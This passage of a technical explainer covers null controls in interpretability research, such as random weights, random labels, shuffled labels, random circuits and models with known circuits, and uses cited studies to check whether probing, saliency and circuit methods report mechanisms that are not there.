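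To test whether a method reports a mechanism that isn't there, a researcher needs a case without the mechanism. She can create one by randomizing the network's weights or the labels, or by choosing the circuit at random. She can also test the method on a model whose mechanism she already knows, to check that the method finds it.

### Random weights

The best-known test of this kind comes from image recognition and uses saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and checked whether the maps changed.

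Maps based on plain gradients changed, but Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same maps throughout. It outlined the bird in a photo even when the network could no longer recognize birds. An edge detector, which finds outlines without using any network, produced very similar pictures. The maps had looked convincing because people expect an object's outline to matter.

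The result can depend on the similarity measure. Maps from integrated gradients, the technique that EAP-IG adapts for circuits, still showed a recognizable bird after several blocks of layers had random weights. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, the maps also remained similar to the originals by rank correlation. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Circuit overlap has the same weakness if researchers rank components only by the size of their scores, because a head then counts as shared even if it helps with one task and hurts the other.

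*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the test's result also depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, a good map and an edge detector will both highlight it. The study therefore used images with several objects and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. Its maps highlighted the object that determined each model's answer and differed from its maps for a random network. This design resembles a control pair because the task changes while the inputs stay the same, but each task has its own model.

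Circuits are harder to test this way because a network with random weights can't do the task, so the denominator of the faithfulness ratio is close to zero. Researchers can still measure overlap. Suppose the circuits for addition and subtraction overlap by 0.7 in a trained model. An overlap of 0.6 in copies with random weights would mean that most of the overlap comes from the architecture and the method, while an overlap of 0.1 would mean that most of it comes from training. But training also produces the general-purpose components that every task needs, so researchers would still need to compare addition with an unrelated task.

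### How good a random network can look

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper first released in December 2025 and since revised, collects results like these from across the field. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content, because the researchers tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

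The experimenters repeated this with BERT, an older language model from Google. They gave it random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then tested whether the main dimensions of variation in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Some did, with p-values below 0.05, as one would expect from so many tests. If no relationship exists, about 50 in every 1,000 tests should give such a result.

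A probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance, and multiple testing doesn't explain this result. A random network still turns each word into the same starting vector wherever it appears, so a probe can learn that some of these vectors are more common in negative reviews. The information comes from the text, and the probe can use it as long as the network preserves enough of it.

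The remedy in the paper is to compare the trained network with many random ones. The researcher calculates a score $T$ for the trained network, such as the accuracy of a probe, and scores $T_1,\dots,T_B$ for $B$ random networks, using the same method each time. The p-value is

$$\hat{p}=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks with } T_b\ge T}{B+1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the result is significant at the 5% level only if the trained network beats all of them.

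The paper applies this test to three properties, with 100 random networks each. Probes for sentiment in the trained BERT model beat guessing in every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on random networks in any layer. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better than those on random networks only in the middle layers. The third property was the latitude and longitude of places, tested in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The random networks in this test kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. These embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and they still explained about 38% after passing through random layers. The later layers of the trained model explained significantly more than the random layers did.

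The location test is a graded null model, which randomizes only part of what training produced. A researcher can also randomize a single block of layers, rotate the activations at one layer in a random direction, or use a partly trained checkpoint. These variants take little compute, and some need only one forward pass. They can also be more informative than a fully random network. If addition and subtraction circuits overlap because both tasks use digits, much of the overlap may remain when the embeddings are intact and everything else is random. In the length-generalization study, a checkpoint from before the model had learned either task could be another null model.

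Sparse autoencoders rewrite activations as combinations of features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each. Another language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature, then used it to judge which highlighted words activated that feature.

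In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred. A consistent link between tokens and activations therefore seems enough for a good score. The difference between trained and random models was clearer in the smallest models than in the largest, so a method that passes this control on a small model may fail it on a large one.

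The features of random and trained models differed in a way the scores did not measure. In random models, most features responded to one or a few tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they were more abstract. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that the usual scores are insufficient, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

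### Too many explanations that fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error from a more serious problem, non-identifiability. Estimation error comes from small samples, uncorrected tests or variation between training runs, and researchers can reduce it with more data and better statistics. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind doesn't help.

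The paper's example is a model with an input of 0 or 1 and two internal components, A and B, that both copy the input. The output is 1 if either component is 1. The model behaves identically with only A working, only B working or both working, so all three circuits have perfect faithfulness. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A alone and B alone.

A different intervention can identify the correct circuit. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the real model outputs 1, but a circuit with only B still outputs 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, so the correct circuit contains both. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

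Such ties can distort a comparison between tasks. Suppose a model uses A and B in exactly the same way for addition and subtraction. If the method happens to return A for addition and B for subtraction, the measured overlap is 0. A control with random weights wouldn't reveal this error, but comparing the circuits found on two halves of the addition examples might, because the method would sometimes choose A for one half and B for the other.

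Real circuits have the same difficulty. According to the paper, Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, including in random networks. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how one network works. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods prevented a direct comparison.

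Causal abstraction is stricter than measuring faithfulness, but it doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. A researcher proposes an algorithm, such as column addition with a carry, and a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. She then runs the network on one sum and replaces the activations that supposedly represent the carry with those from another sum. If the network's answer changes the way the algorithm's answer would, that counts as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

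Most studies use linear maps, but the definition also allows nonlinear ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, arbitrarily powerful maps can match any neural network to any algorithm. A perfect match then gives no information about the network. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is informative only when combined with an assumption about how models encode information, such as that they encode it linearly.

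A flexible map could find the same carry variable in addition and subtraction even if the model had none. A control pair would help detect this. If the same kind of map also finds a carry variable while the model is copying a number, the map is too flexible to support the claim that addition and subtraction share a mechanism.

### Random labels

A probe can also be too flexible, and random labels can show this without changing the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* constructs such labels for part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns one of 45 tags to each word. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred, so if "cat" got tag 17, it had tag 17 in every sentence. The probe can learn these labels only by memorizing each word's tag.

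They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on random labels}$$

These are their results, in per cent, for probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates GPT-2.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
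| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large MLP can memorize random tags almost as well. The MLP's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe on the second layer has an accuracy of 96.6%, slightly lower than on the first, but its selectivity is higher, at 31.4 points.

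Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that accuracy on random labels depends on more than the probe, contrary to Hewitt and Liang's assumption. They trained a prefix, a set of vectors placed before the sentence, so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag without a separate classifier. They compared this method with an MLP probe and a logistic regression probe, on trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

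| Probe | Trained network, real tags | Trained network, random tags | Random network, real tags | Random network, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| MLP | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Logistic regression | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |

The prefix has the worst selectivity of the three, since it learns 74.48% of the random tags. But it does best on the random-network control, where it seems to learn the least by itself. There, it predicts the real tags hardly better than always guessing the most common tag, which would be right 12.58% of the time.

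The random tags were much easier to learn from the trained network with all three methods, so accuracy on them depends on the network as well as the probe. This is likely because words are easier to tell apart in a trained network, and the random tags depend only on word identity. So low selectivity may mean that word identity is easy to read from the network, rather than that the probe is too powerful. Testing each probe with both real and random labels, on both trained and random networks, helps distinguish these explanations.

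A further refinement shuffles the real labels within groups instead of drawing new ones. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* for a probe on two language models. They let each model reason step by step, then copied its activations at each token, one at a time, into a run where it had to answer immediately. They labelled an activation successful if the answer was correct, and trained a linear probe to predict this label.

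Activations from early in the reasoning have a higher success rate, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position and predicting the success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. This preserves the success rate at each position but removes any other connection between activation and label.

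Performance here is the probability that a probe ranks a random successful activation above a random unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over 25 tasks, the real probes scored 0.836 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.796 for Qwen2.5-7B, while the control probes scored 0.552 and 0.532. Position alone therefore explains only a small part of the result. The real probe beat the control on every task in both models.

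The same idea would work for de Varda and colleagues' correlation between circuit loading and correct answers. A researcher could shuffle which problems count as solved, but only among problems with the same number of terms, digits and carries. If the shuffled data gave a similar correlation, these aspects of difficulty would be enough to explain it.

### Random circuits

Another control keeps the real network and labels but replaces the circuit with a random one of the same size. It resembles the matched random ablations that Li and Subramani used, but it can also test whether a circuit is sufficient. The researcher draws, say, 99 random circuits and measures the faithfulness of each. If exactly one is at least as faithful as the real circuit, the formula used for random networks gives a p-value of 2/100, or 0.02.

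*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used random circuits to check a reinforcement-learning agent that finds circuits in GPT-2 small by removing edges. For seven tasks the agent had not trained on, its circuits had between 480 and 1,175 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. In each task, a random set of the same number of edges failed to preserve the behaviour.

This comparison is easy to pass, as was the one with Sheng and Fu's random sets. A harder comparison would draw the random edges from the 3,000 that attribution had already ranked highest before the agent started. The test involves no second task, so a circuit of general-purpose components would also pass it, although Khadka calls it a check of specificity.

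Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for three criteria: a circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, the behaviour should be localized in the circuit, and the circuit should be minimal, with no unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met all three criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

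Minimality matters particularly for comparisons between tasks. A component that can be removed from a circuit without making a difference doesn't belong there, but it still counts towards the overlap, so a high overlap between two circuits could consist mainly of such components. Kisako and colleagues suspected something similar when their number-conversion circuits worked surprisingly well on calculation. Testing the shared components for minimality before calculating the overlap would reduce this risk.

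### Models with known circuits

All these controls test for false positives in cases without a mechanism. To measure how often a method reaches the right conclusion, researchers need models whose mechanism they already know. Tracr, a compiler, turns a short program into transformer weights, so each step of the program has a known place in the model. InterpBench is a collection of small models trained to implement given circuits, which makes their weights more like those of ordinary models than Tracr's are.

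In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten InterpBench tasks to test faithfulness itself. They altered each known circuit by swapping some of its components for others, then compared circuits of equal size. They counted a circuit as better if its answers agreed more often with the full model's on new prompts.

Replacing the signals outside the circuit with values from other prompts gave the worse of two altered circuits the higher faithfulness score in 0.7% to 16.3% of comparisons, depending on the task. When the replacement values were zeros, the range was 8.4% to 70.2%. In one task, faithfulness measured with zeros was higher for the wrong circuit in 71.7% of comparisons between an altered circuit and the known one, and the higher-scoring circuit agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average.

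The likely cause is that the remaining components receive unusual inputs, which affect some circuits more than others. Geng and colleagues selected 100 persistent errors and restored some of the original signals, which corrected the ranking in 96 of them. Their measure of agreement has some of the same problem, because it also replaces everything outside the circuit with values from other prompts. Still, their results show that a ranking by faithfulness can depend heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. If addition's circuit scores higher on subtraction than copying's circuit does, researchers should check that the difference holds with a second type of ablation.

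This study compares circuits for a single task, so it doesn't measure how often a control pair leads to the wrong conclusion. Models with known circuits would make that possible:

1. Build models that perform a related pair of tasks and an unrelated third task. In half of them, the related tasks share a module, such as one that computes carries. In the other half, each has its own.
2. Use the same format for all the tasks, and include some components that every task needs.
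3. Have someone who doesn't know which models share the module extract the circuits, compare the related pair with the control pair, and decide whether there is a shared mechanism.
4. Count the wrong decisions separately for the two halves.

The half of the models without a shared circuit gives the false positive rate. If none of 20 such models produced a false positive, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. With 60 models, the limit would be about 5%. These rates would apply most directly to models of the same kind. A large language model may have more redundant components or use the same components in more complicated ways.

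### Which control excludes which explanation

Lan and colleagues propose a system for auditing claims about the internal mechanisms of models. They list a lack of sanity checks as one pitfall, and their guideline is to "run method on null baselines and verify degradation", using baselines such as random models, scrambled labels and shuffled weights. An auditor would also need to know which explanation each baseline can rule out, because a study can pass the check against one baseline and fail the check against another.

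| Control | Rival explanation it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control pair | General-purpose components, trends in training or the method produce the same pattern for any two tasks. A pair with matching formats can also exclude the format. | Both pairs' circuits may be artefacts. |
| Network with random weights | The architecture, the input and the method produce the result without any training. | Training may have produced components that every task needs. |
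| Random weights with trained embeddings | The result comes from information in the embeddings. | Later layers may contain general-purpose components. |
| Random labels | The probe memorizes the labels by itself. | The model may not use the information that the probe finds. |
| Labels shuffled within groups | The result comes only from differences between groups, such as position or number of digits. | Another cause may vary within the groups. |
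| Random circuit of the same size and composition | Any circuit of this kind would do as well. | The circuit may matter equally for every task. |
| Model with a known circuit | The method can't recover a mechanism, or can't tell shared mechanisms from separate ones. | The method may work less well on large language models. |
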